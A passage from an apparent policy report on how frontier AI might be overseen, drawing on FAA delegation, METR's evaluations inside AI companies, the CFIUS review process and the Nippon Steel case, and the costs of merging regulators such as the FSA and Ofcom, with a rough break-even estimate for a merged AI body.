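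Approval has one advantage that doesn't depend on good tests. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies earn more from new products than old ones, so they behave well toward a regulator whose permission they will need again. Boeing seldom needs approval for an entirely new design, which may help explain why it took the risk. AI developers release new models several times a year, so they would be in the same position as drug companies.

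### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, has evaluated some models before their release since 2023. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes similar work by several groups on GPT-5. Newer evaluations cover a company rather than a single product. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave the evaluators their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. In October 2026 Anthropic went further, giving six METR staff access much like an employee's.

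This differs from the FAA's arrangement more than it resembles it. In both cases, though, the people doing the checking work inside the company, where they can learn things that an official visiting for a month would not find.

| | FAA-authorised employee at a manufacturer | METR evaluator at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The manufacturer | METR |
| Pay from the company under review | Yes | No, though companies provide access and computing |
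| Basis for the work | Federal law | An agreement with the company |
| Effect of a bad finding | The part does not get approval | None in law |
| Publication | Normally none | Public report, after the company has checked it for confidential information |

METR is freer to criticise AI companies publicly than a Boeing employee acting for the FAA would be to criticise Boeing. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for this work. In 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* replied publicly that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion.

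But METR's finding did not oblige Anthropic to do anything, whereas an FAA-authorised employee who refuses to sign can hold up an aircraft. METR also depends on companies' continued goodwill and on what they choose to show it. It can test a public model without the developer's help, as it has done with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it needs a company's cooperation to test a model used only internally.

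A law could give evaluators the legal standing of FAA delegates while keeping them employed separately from the developer. A regulator would choose or approve the evaluators, and the developer would have to give them access and respond to a bad finding before releasing the model. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have some of this standing, but the developer would hire and pay them. Drawing on the 2020 aviation law, the AI law could also penalize a company that cuts off or pressures an evaluator after an unwelcome result. The regulator would need some specialists of its own, because the FAA's mistake with the MAX was to leave the newest part of the design to people whose work it could not check.

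## Foreign investment: a security review committee of many departments

A committee reviews foreign takeovers of American companies, whereas reactors, medicines and aircraft each have a single regulator. The nine departments and White House offices on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) decide together whether a deal threatens national security. If they cannot agree, the president decides. The committee handles classified intelligence and companies' secrets, and it approves risky deals with conditions more often than the president blocks them. In 2024 a group of senators suggested CFIUS as one possible template for overseeing frontier AI models.

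### From study group to statute

President Gerald Ford set up the committee by executive order in 1975. For its first 13 years it could study foreign investments, but no law gave the president a specific power to stop one. The American AI evaluator is now in roughly that position. In 1988 the Exon-Florio amendment added section 721 to the Defense Production Act. It let the president block a deal on credible evidence that the foreign buyer might threaten national security. A 2007 law gave the committee itself a statutory basis.

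A further law in 2018 extended the committee's reach beyond takeovers to smaller stakes in companies that work with critical technologies, infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and to purchases of land near military sites. The law also made some filings compulsory. The rest are still voluntary, but the committee can review a deal that nobody filed, with no time limit, according to Mondaq's *Observations On The CFIUS Known Investor Program*.

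The Treasury chairs the committee. The other members are the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and the White House offices for trade and for science and technology. The Agriculture Department joins for deals that involve farming. The Labor Department and the Director of National Intelligence take part without a vote. If each of the nine members had to coordinate directly with every other, there would be 36 links between them. Because the Treasury runs the process, the number needed is closer to eight, one between the Treasury and each other member.

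### One filing, from draft to monitoring

| Stage | What happens | Longest time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The companies send a draft notice and the committee comments | 10 business days, or 14 days |
| Formal notice | The committee accepts the notice or asks for changes | 14 days |
| Review | Members look for security risks and clear the harmless deals | 45 days |
| Investigation | Members study the remaining deals and negotiate conditions | 45 days |
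| Extension | One only, in extraordinary circumstances | 15 days |
| Referral | The president decides and must announce the decision | 15 days |
| **Total** | | **148 days** |

The time limits on the first two stages apply only if the companies accept that the committee has authority over the deal. In 2025 the first stage averaged about five business days and the second about three and a half. A deal that involves a foreign government or critical infrastructure goes to an investigation unless the committee finds that the deal will do no harm.

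Companies can start with a declaration, a shorter form that the committee must answer within 30 days. If the committee then asks for a full notice, the whole process can take up to 178 days. Cozen O'Connor's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report to Congress* therefore suggests that a declaration may just add time when a deal raises obvious security questions.

If the committee clears a deal with conditions, the company signs an agreement with the government, and the Treasury and at least one other department check that the company keeps it. The committee will not reopen a cleared deal unless the company gave false information or seriously broke the agreement.

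The committee's deadlines pause whenever Congress fails to fund its members. Three funding gaps between October 2025 and April 2026 paused them for more than 120 days in total. The longest gap, 76 days, paused them for the whole committee even though it affected only parts of the Department of Homeland Security. If the committee had accepted a notice on 15 December 2025 and needed the full 90 days to examine it, the review would have taken 170 days and ended on 2 June 2026.

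### The figures for 2025

CFIUS (2026) announced its latest annual report in August. The figures below come from the CFIUS report itself.

| Filings and outcomes in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Declarations | 140 |
| – cleared within the 30-day stage | 92 |
| – told to file a full notice | 36 |
| Full notices | 207 |
| – that went to an investigation | 114 |
| – that the companies withdrew | 61 |
| – that they withdrew and filed again | 51 |
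| – that they withdrew, abandoning the deal | 10 |
| – on which the committee placed conditions | 25 |
| – that ended in a presidential ban | 2 |
| Agreements and conditions under monitoring at the end of the year | 234 |

Bans are rare. Over ten years, companies filed 2,263 notices and presidents made nine decisions. If each of the committee's nine members had an independent 90% chance of being satisfied with a deal, all nine would agree only about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). The committee reaches agreement far more often, because its members bargain with each other and a doubtful department can ask for conditions instead of withholding approval. The number of bans understates how often the government stops a deal. In seven cases in 2025, companies abandoned their deals because the committee could find no adequate conditions or the companies would not accept the ones it proposed. Kirkland &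 Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) also notes a rise in abandoned deals.

Needing so many signatures mainly causes delay. Half of the cases that closed in an investigation took 91 days or more, so many ran up to the deadline, as drug reviews do. When time runs out, the companies often withdraw the notice, with the committee's permission, and file it again. According to Clifford Chance (2026), companies did this with 25% of notices in 2025, up from 18% in 2023. The committee says most of these companies had just learned that their deal posed a risk and wanted time to consider the committee's terms.

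Refiling lets the company avoid a referral to the president and the committee avoid missing a deadline. Some deals that clear on the second filing would otherwise have failed. But each new notice restarts the day count, so a deal that took 180 days can appear in the statistics as two cases of 90 days. An AI law that set a 30-day limit and allowed refiling would have the same loophole.

The annual report gives no figure for staff costs or fee income. Each department pays its own staff, so the total staff cost is hard to work out from outside. When the Treasury introduced filing fees in 2020, the top rate was $300,000, for deals worth at least $750 million. That is 0.002% of the price of a $15 billion takeover, so legal fees and delays are the main burden on the companies.

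Monitoring looks thin, as officials made only 40 site visits in 2025, about one for every six agreements. In 2024 they made 79 visits and the committee imposed five penalties, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. The committee also looks for deals that nobody filed. In 2025 it found thousands of possible ones, examined 90, opened 62 official inquiries and requested nine filings.

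### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel announced that it would buy U.S. Steel, based in Pittsburgh, for about $15 billion. The committee received the companies' notice on 14 March 2024. It was an election year, Pennsylvania was a contested state, and Joe Biden and Donald Trump had both publicly opposed the deal before the committee finished its review.

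The committee was worried that Nippon Steel might cut production in the United States, according to VOA. The companies revised their proposals three times, but a letter in mid-December showed that the agencies were still divided (The Japan Times (2024)). Press reports summarised by Linklaters named the trade representative, Katherine Tai, and the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, as opponents. Defense, Justice, State and the Treasury reportedly did not share their objections. On 23 December the committee told the companies that it had reached no consensus and had referred the deal to Biden, according to U.S. Steel (2024). That was 284 days after it received the notice. The companies had withdrawn and refiled in September, which restarted the review period.

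Biden blocked Nippon Steel's proposed acquisition of United States Steel on 3 January 2025. His order found credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security, and found that other laws were not enough to deal with the threat (Federal Register, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, 2025). The order doesn't describe the evidence or explain why conditions on the deal would not have worked. Biden said in a separate statement that a domestically owned steel industry was a national security priority (White House, *Statement on the President's Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition*, 2025). Nippon Steel (2025) called the decision political and a violation of due process.

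#### What a court could do

Three days later the companies filed two lawsuits (Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel (2025)). One asked for a new review (Cleary Gottlieb, *President Biden Issues Order Blocking the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel* (2025)). A court was unlikely to decide whether the deal was dangerous, because section 721 exempts the president's findings from court review.

They could challenge the procedure. In 2014 a federal appeals court had ruled partly in favour of Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the government must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply. It did not judge whether the wind farms were a threat. A company that wins on this ground gets a fairer hearing, but the president may still reach the same decision.

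#### The second president

No court had ruled on the steel deal by 7 April 2025, when Trump ordered a fresh review in the White House's *Review of Proposed United States Steel Corporation Acquisition*. The committee had 45 days to report, giving each member's position and reasons. It sent its recommendation on 21 May, and on 13 June Trump issued a new order under the same title, also in the Federal Register. The order repeated Biden's finding that the buyer might threaten national security, but said a signed agreement could deal with the threat. The agreement committed Nippon Steel to invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028. It also gave the American government a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

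Two presidents therefore started from the same finding and reached opposite results 161 days apart. The companies had changed little in between, but the government had changed and the departments on the committee had new heads. Trade experts said in S&P Global's *Experts warn Biden’s blocking of US Steel-Nippon Deal potentially damaging* (2025) that Biden's decision could damage the committee's legitimacy.

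The fairest defence of the system is that it worked as Congress designed it, because officials who could not agree passed the decision to a president whom voters can remove. Biden weakened that defence by announcing his answer while the officials were still working. The consensus rule made this worse, since two reluctant members out of nine were apparently enough to put the decision in his hands. Under majority voting, the committee might well have cleared the deal, and Biden would then have had to overrule it openly.

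### What an AI committee could borrow

The committee's way of handling secrets would suit AI review well. Its members can discuss classified intelligence about a buyer, and the law requires them to keep companies' information confidential, including the fact that a company has filed. A developer that must describe how it protects its model weights would want the same confidentiality.

The Director of National Intelligence can inform the committee's members about a threat but has no vote. Gottheimer's bill, by contrast, would have the NSA judge models that could also help it spy. A similar committee would let the NSA test a model's hacking ability and leave the decision to others.

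Flexible membership partly addresses the objection that an AI body would lack knowledge of particular fields. The committee adds the Agriculture Department for a farm deal and can consult the health department. An AI committee could bring in the health department for a model good at biology and leave it out for one good only at hacking.

The committee's most useful feature is probably the range of conditions it can impose. In 2025 it cleared 15 notices after signing agreements or issuing orders, while two ended in bans. Typical conditions limit who may see a technology, keep certain facilities in the United States, or require a government-approved security officer and independent audits. Each has an obvious equivalent for an AI model, such as releasing it only to vetted customers or storing its weights on approved computers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had no such list of conditions,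 and its letter led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone.

Conditions suit a takeover better than an AI model in one respect. A steel company changes little over several years, so an agreement from 2025 still makes sense in 2028. An agreement about a model could be out of date after the next update, and a committee that manages 40 site visits a year would struggle to keep up. The committee's planned fast track offers a way round this. Investors from allied countries would describe their business and ownership to the Treasury before they have a deal to file, so the committee could start each case with most of the background. AI developers could do the same with their security practices.

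The committee's faults would also carry over to an AI review body, and some would do more harm there. Because the committee keeps its cases confidential, companies have very few published decisions to learn from. The law lists ten specific factors for judging a deal, plus any others the president or the committee considers appropriate. Lawyers who handle many deals learn how members think, and companies pay them for that knowledge. A small AI developer filing its first model would be at a disadvantage against OpenAI or Google.

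Secret AI reviews would harm outsiders more than secret merger reviews do, because people who use a model have a direct interest in the test results, whereas few customers need to know who owns a parts supplier. A committee could protect weights and test methods and still publish a short decision on each model, with its reasons and conditions.

The current timetable of up to 148 days before any refiling is too long for AI, though the mismatch is smaller than with nuclear licensing. The short declaration would fit better. The committee cleared about two thirds of declarations within a month in 2025, and an AI committee could use the same kind of filing for models that show no new dangerous abilities.

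### The proposals and the replies

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a plan for licensing frontier models, which AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) reproduces. The plan gave four options for the licensing authority: a new committee of departments that Congress could model on CFIUS, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, or a new agency. The argument for the committee was that it would draw on each department's knowledge and keep the departments in touch with each other. By December the senators had chosen an office in the Commerce Department, according to Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Their bill gave no other agency the power to block that office, the power that had stalled the steel deal.

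ControlAI, a campaign group, also lists a "CFIUS-like coordinating body" as one place to put a regulator that would license AI developers. It advises against putting the regulator in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies. This supports using a committee, where those agencies could contribute without being in charge.

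The idea came up again in May 2026, when the White House was considering a review of new models by several agencies, possibly without the power to stop a release (Ticong (2026), in *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch*). The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that such a review would in effect require the government's permission before release. The executive order that followed in June involved several departments but has little else in common with CFIUS. It provides for no vote, has no law behind it and does not require a decision to be announced. The Super Intelligence Force also brings departments together, but it coordinates policy rather than deciding cases. Australia's new committee reviews individual cases, but it only advises agencies on the government's own AI.

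De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that a security review before release can be reasonable, but objects to one without published thresholds, fixed timelines, understandable outcomes and someone accountable for them. CFIUS has fixed timelines, though companies can get around them by refiling, and the president is accountable for the few cases that get that far. Its outcomes are hard to understand. De Mooy points to the export rules on encryption, under which the government published the key lengths that required a licence but kept its assessment methods secret. An AI committee could likewise publish its thresholds and keep its methods secret.

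Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes that a single agency with a statutory basis impose conditions much like the committee's. The agency would require a fix and monitoring for a narrow way around a model's safeguards, limit access to fewer customers for a moderate danger, and issue an emergency order only for an acute threat. The government would have to justify each restriction in writing, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim against earlier tests of the same model. Nine departments that must all agree could hardly work that fast.

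The strongest reason to prefer Rasser's design is that most departments on a committee have nobody who can test a frontier model. A committee can combine what its members know, but for testing most of them would have to rely on the Commerce Department's evaluators, about 30 people by Rasser's count, or on the NSA. The Treasury's foreign investment staff also wanted their own specialists. In 2025, fifty years after the foreign investment committee began, they set up an Office of Research and Analysis with scientists, engineers and data specialists to help examine deals.

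## What merging regulators cost and what it changed

CFIUS combines its members' judgements without merging the departments they come from. Some governments have merged whole agencies, and auditors and economists have measured some of the results. None of these mergers involved AI, but their results can be used to test the claim that unified leadership costs less and acts faster.

### One regulator for finance, then two

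In 1997 Britain's new Labour government decided to replace the separate supervisors of banks, insurers, building societies and investment firms with one, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which gained its full powers in December 2001. *FSA review* (Humpherson, Hall and Langham, 2007) counts 11 merged regulators, including every body the FSA had replaced by 2005, while other accounts often say about nine. Its three authors worked at the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending.

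Supporters expected economies of scale from shared offices and computers, and economies of scope because the same staff could follow a financial group that sold both bank accounts and insurance. *Revisiting the Rationale for a Single National Financial Services Regulator* (Briault, 2002), written by an FSA director, reviewed the authority's early progress towards these aims, but the NAO did not examine its performance until 2007. Budgets from before and after the merger are hard to compare because the FSA also began regulating mortgages in 2004 and general insurance in 2005, so a bigger budget could reflect wider responsibilities rather than lower efficiency.

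In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that relied heavily on short-term borrowing. The House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty to supervise the bank. The FSA's internal review found that too few people had been supervising Northern Rock and that managers had not properly checked their work. In 2009 Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman, criticised an approach that examined firms one at a time and put too much trust in markets. The FSA, the Bank of England and the Treasury shared responsibility for financial stability, and none of them had adequate control over risks to the system as a whole.

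These inquiries mainly blamed poor supervision, not the merger. The United States had many separate financial regulators and suffered a crisis too, so the episode is weak evidence for either arrangement. It does show that a merger can leave an important task unassigned if the merged body still shares responsibility for it with other bodies.

The government that took office in 2010 thought the FSA's job was too broad, since it ran from the safety of global banks to the sales practices of small financial advisers. In 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, took over supervising the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) became responsible for how firms treat customers. A national AI body that had to test frontier models and handle complaints about chatbots could face the same problem.

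The Treasury had estimated that splitting the FSA into the FCA and PRA would cost between £115 million and £175 million, according to Insurance Age's *Creating FCA and PRA to cost up to £175m*. The National Audit Office's *Regulating financial services* (2014) put the two new regulators' forecast cost for 2013–14 at £664 million, 24% more than the FSA had cost the year before. But the new regulators also planned closer and more forward-looking supervision, so the split explains only part of the increase.

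### One watchdog or three

Britain was one of many countries that merged their financial supervisors. In *Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?* (2006), Čihák and Podpiera, both economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compared countries with and without a single supervisor. The IMF grades how well countries comply with international standards for supervising banks, insurers and securities markets. Čihák and Podpiera turned these grades into scores and used regression, a statistical method that can allow for other differences between countries, such as income.

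| Question | Sample | Countries with a single supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Is banking supervision better? | 65 countries, 12 with a single supervisor | 14 points higher on a scale from 30 to 120, but only about 5 points after allowing for income, which could be chance |
| Is supervision of insurance and securities better? | 36 countries | Better on some measures, even after allowing for income |
| Is quality more even across the three sectors? | 36 countries | Yes, by a modest amount |
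| Do they need fewer supervisors? | 55 to 64 countries | No significant difference |
| Did merging slow the growth in staff from 1996 to 2003? | 61 countries, 14 of which merged in 1998–2002 | Staff grew by 16%, against an average of 23% for all 61, which could be chance |

The quality results are the best evidence for merging, but Čihák and Podpiera warn that merging may not have caused them, because governments may be more likely to merge supervisors that already work well. The study measured compliance with standards, not whether banks survived. Countries with single supervisors did not appear to have fewer banking crises, and the data predate the 2007–08 crisis.

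The staff results are evidence against large savings but do not rule out small ones, because some mergers were recent, some of the new bodies had taken on extra duties, and the figures excluded support staff, whose jobs overlap the most. However, countries that had merged their regulators before 1998 increased their supervisory staff by 41% over the same period, so waiting longer did not obviously produce savings.

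The study also counted a country as having a single supervisor if one body checked the soundness of banks, insurers and securities firms, even when a separate body protected consumers, as in Australia and the Netherlands. Britain adopted a similar split in 2013, so the study is little help in judging whether that change was wise.

Later reforms did not settle which supervisory structure works best. Masciandaro and Quintyn (2009), in *Reforming financial supervision and the role of central banks*, reviewed the changes of 1998 to 2008 and found that arrangements had become more varied than ever. Governments also reorganise for political reasons, but if one structure had been clearly better, more of them would probably have adopted it.

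### A merger with its costs on record

The costs are clearer for Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, which replaced five bodies in December 2003, three years after the government announced the merger. The official forecast gave a figure only for the preparatory work, £5 million. The National Audit Office's *The creation of Ofcom* (2006) added up costs including redundancies, empty buildings and the loan that paid for the merger, and reached £79.3 million. The true cost could be much higher, because nobody had recorded the time staff spent closing the old bodies.

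Some of the expense was avoidable. About £4.5 million went on a detailed plan that consultants produced before Ofcom had a chief executive, and the chief executive, once appointed, went back over much of it.

Ofcom cost £121.6 million to run in 2009–10, according to the National Audit Office's *The effectiveness of converged regulation* (2010). That was 14% less than the £140.9 million, adjusted for inflation, that the five bodies it replaced had cost. The difference grows to 27% after allowing for Ofcom's new duties and for value added tax, which three of the old bodies had largely avoided. Staff numbers fell from 1,062 to 865, but the staff bill rose by about a third before adjusting for inflation, partly because Ofcom chose to hire fewer, better-paid people.

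If the old bodies' costs had risen steadily with inflation, Ofcom would have saved only about £33 million in its first six full years, less than half the cost of the merger. Adjusting for £8 million a year in VAT and for Ofcom's new duties raises the savings to about £92 million. On that basis, the merger paid for itself only in the sixth year. These estimates are rough because some merger costs also passed through Ofcom's own accounts and may be counted twice.

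Ofcom claimed savings of £48.2 million from its five largest efficiency measures, but the National Audit Office accepted £22.5 million. Ofcom had counted a departed employee's salary as a new saving every year, whereas the auditors compared actual spending at the start and end of the period.

### Twenty-two agencies in one department

Congress created the US Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the department opened in March 2003 with 22 agencies and about 170,000 staff. No AI body would need a merger this large, so its costs are a poor guide to the cost of creating one, but the merger does show how long integration can take.

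The Government Accountability Office put the transformation of the US Department of Homeland Security on its list of high-risk government programmes in January 2003, before the department had opened. It narrowed the listing in 2013 to management functions such as finance, purchasing and computer systems, and in 2023 to finance and information technology. Both were still on the list in 2025, 22 years after the merger. The department did much useful work in that time, but its leaders also had to keep fixing how it was run.

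The merger also left out the FBI and the CIA, whose failure to share information before the attacks was a main reason for reform. An American AI body could have the same gap if the National Security Agency kept its hacking tests and classified findings separate.

Agencies inside a large department can lose influence too. The Federal Emergency Management Agency was independent until it joined the Department of Homeland Security in 2003. After its poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress strengthened it and gave it more autonomy within the department. A small team of AI evaluators could lose influence in the same way inside a ministry with many other priorities.

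### The usual price of reorganising

The National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government* (2010) surveyed 51 British reorganisations from 2005 to 2009. They cost about £780 million, an average of £15 million each, and the most complex mergers typically cost over £25 million. Staff costs made up 41% of the total. These included redundancy payments and pay rises for people whose new colleagues earned more.

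The auditors considered this an underestimate, partly because it left out lost output and the costs to other affected bodies. A third of the organisations reported a short-term fall in productivity, and three-fifths reported a fall in morale.

The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimated the cost of lost output by assuming that 20% of staff lose 20% of their productivity for ten months, according to Johnstone (2019) in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*. That equals about 3.3% of a year's staff costs (0.2 × 0.2 × 10/12). For Britain's business and energy department, formed in 2016, the estimate is £34 million, more than twice the usual direct cost.

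Aligning pay can account for most of the cost of a merger. Creating the Department for Work and Pensions in 2001 cost about £173 million, of which £140 million went on bringing two sets of salaries into line. Agencies that test AI models have to pay their specialists well, and a merger gives everyone else in the new body a reason to ask for the same.

The Institute for Government's *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010) found that a new organisation takes at least two years to settle and three or more to start producing the expected benefits. Reorganisations also tend to cost more than forecast. Four Scottish mergers cost at least £12 million more than their £30 million forecast, according to Public Sector Executive's *Scotland must learn lessons from public sector mergers*. *Whitehall underestimates costs of scrapping quangos, says NAO* (Johnstone, 2012) reported that a British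 programme to close or merge public bodies could cost £830 million, against an original estimate of £425 million.

Mergers can still save money. The National Audit Office describes a reorganisation of health service bodies that cost £61 million and was on course to save £255 million by 2008–09. The health department had set a numerical savings target at the start, which many reorganisations lack. In April 2026 the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said merging small government bodies "could go a long way" towards giving taxpayers value for money. Small bodies each need their own accounts, offices and managers, so they probably have more duplication to remove.

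### When a merged AI body would break even

These figures allow a rough estimate for AI. Suppose that a government moves the AI specialists of seven agencies into one body, under these assumptions:

1. The agencies have 200 such people between them, and each costs £150,000 a year, including overheads. The total is £30 million a year.
2. The merger costs £15 million, the average in the British survey.
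3. Lost productivity costs 3.3% of £30 million, or £1 million.
4. Running costs then fall by 14%, as they did at Ofcom before adjustments. That saves £4.2 million a year.
5. The savings begin after three years.

The government has to recover £16 million, which takes 3.8 years at £4.2 million a year. With the three-year wait, the merger breaks even after 6.8 years. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

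| Change | Years to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8 |
| Savings begin at once | 3.8 |
| Running costs fall by 27% | 5.0 |
| Running costs fall by 5% | 13.7 |
| The merger costs £25 million | 9.2 |
| Everyone gets a 5% pay rise from the start | 10.6 |
| The agencies have only 100 specialists | 10.4 |
| Five developers also save £1 million a year each, after three years | 4.7 |
| Running costs do not fall | Never |
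| The merger costs £25 million and running costs fall by 5% | 20.3 |

The break-even date depends mostly on how far running costs fall, which is also the least certain number. The IMF study found no significant reduction in supervisory staff, while the European Commission expected its reform to cut the number of specialists by about half. Tripling the loss of productivity would delay break-even by only about six months. The £15 million is in old prices and would be well over £20 million today, so the row with £25 million may be the more realistic starting point. The estimate also ignores interest, and including it would make every date later.

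The sums are small for a national government. A one-off cost of £16 million is about a quarter of the British AI institute's annual budget, so money is a weak reason for or against merging. The distraction of merging is a better reason for caution, because if evaluators spend ten months working out whom they report to, developers may release several new models in that time.

A merger also has to last long enough to recover its costs. Of the 25 British government departments created since 1980, 13 no longer existed by 2010, and some were gone within two years of being created. Creating an American department requires an act of Congress, and both departments created in that period still existed in 2010.

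Rishi Sunak created Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023, and Andy Burnham dissolved it in July 2026. The AI Security Institute and AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, argues that the department had just got over the disruption of its creation and could consider AI alongside other new technologies. At the assumed costs, a merged AI body that closed after three years would not yet have saved anything.

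### Four effects that people confuse

People who call for a single AI body usually expect four benefits from it, but a government can get some of them without the others.

Pooling experts has some support, but reorganising can drive experts away. When Australia merged its financial supervisors in 1998, experienced staff left and their replacements had to learn several industries at once, according to a review that Čihák and Podpiera cite. Supervision suffered for a time. Splitting the FSA had a similar effect. According to the National Audit Office, 26% of those who resigned from the PRA were high performers. More recently, turnover in one senior grade nearly doubled after Britain's foreign and development ministries merged, according to Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach*.

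AI evaluators can easily find better-paid work, so this risk is probably greater for them than for most officials. A shared laboratory for all the regulators would disturb fewer people than a merger. The Institute for Government found that governments can often save money and improve coordination without restructuring departments.

The best-supported benefit of merging regulators is removing duplicate rules. The IMF study found more even supervision across sectors under a single supervisor, and its limited information on companies' burdens suggested less overlap. But a merger does not by itself change the laws that regulators enforce. Čihák and Podpiera point out that leaving each sector's law as it was makes a merger easier to pass but reduces the benefit. Parliament gave the FSA a single statute for most of its work. A government with no binding rules for frontier models has no duplicates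 to remove yet, but it could avoid creating them.

The claim that merging regulators **speeds up decisions** has the least support. Seven years after Ofcom began work, 44% of interested parties in a National Audit Office survey thought it did not act on issues in good time. Ofcom blamed companies' appeals, which a merger does not reduce. American drug reviews sped up after 1992 without any change in who made the decisions. Reorganising can also slow work down. A committee of MPs found that moving Britain's Government Digital Service to another department in 2024 had caused operational delays, according to Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*.

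Removing a veto can still save time, but a government can do that by appointing a single decision-maker, as Fingleton proposed for nuclear projects, without moving the agencies' staff. A single decision-maker won't shorten delays caused by appeals or a shortage of testers.

Making one person answerable works for decisions the body takes alone. After the Northern Rock crisis, MPs could say plainly that the FSA had failed to supervise the bank. They had more trouble assigning blame for the handling of the crisis, because the FSA, the Bank of England and the Treasury had managed it together.

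The number of committees overseeing a merged agency also matters. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees of Congress. It recommended one main committee in each chamber. Congress never fully adopted this, and later counts exceeded 100, because committees did not want to give up authority over agencies they had overseen before the merger. An American AI body could start with the same problem.
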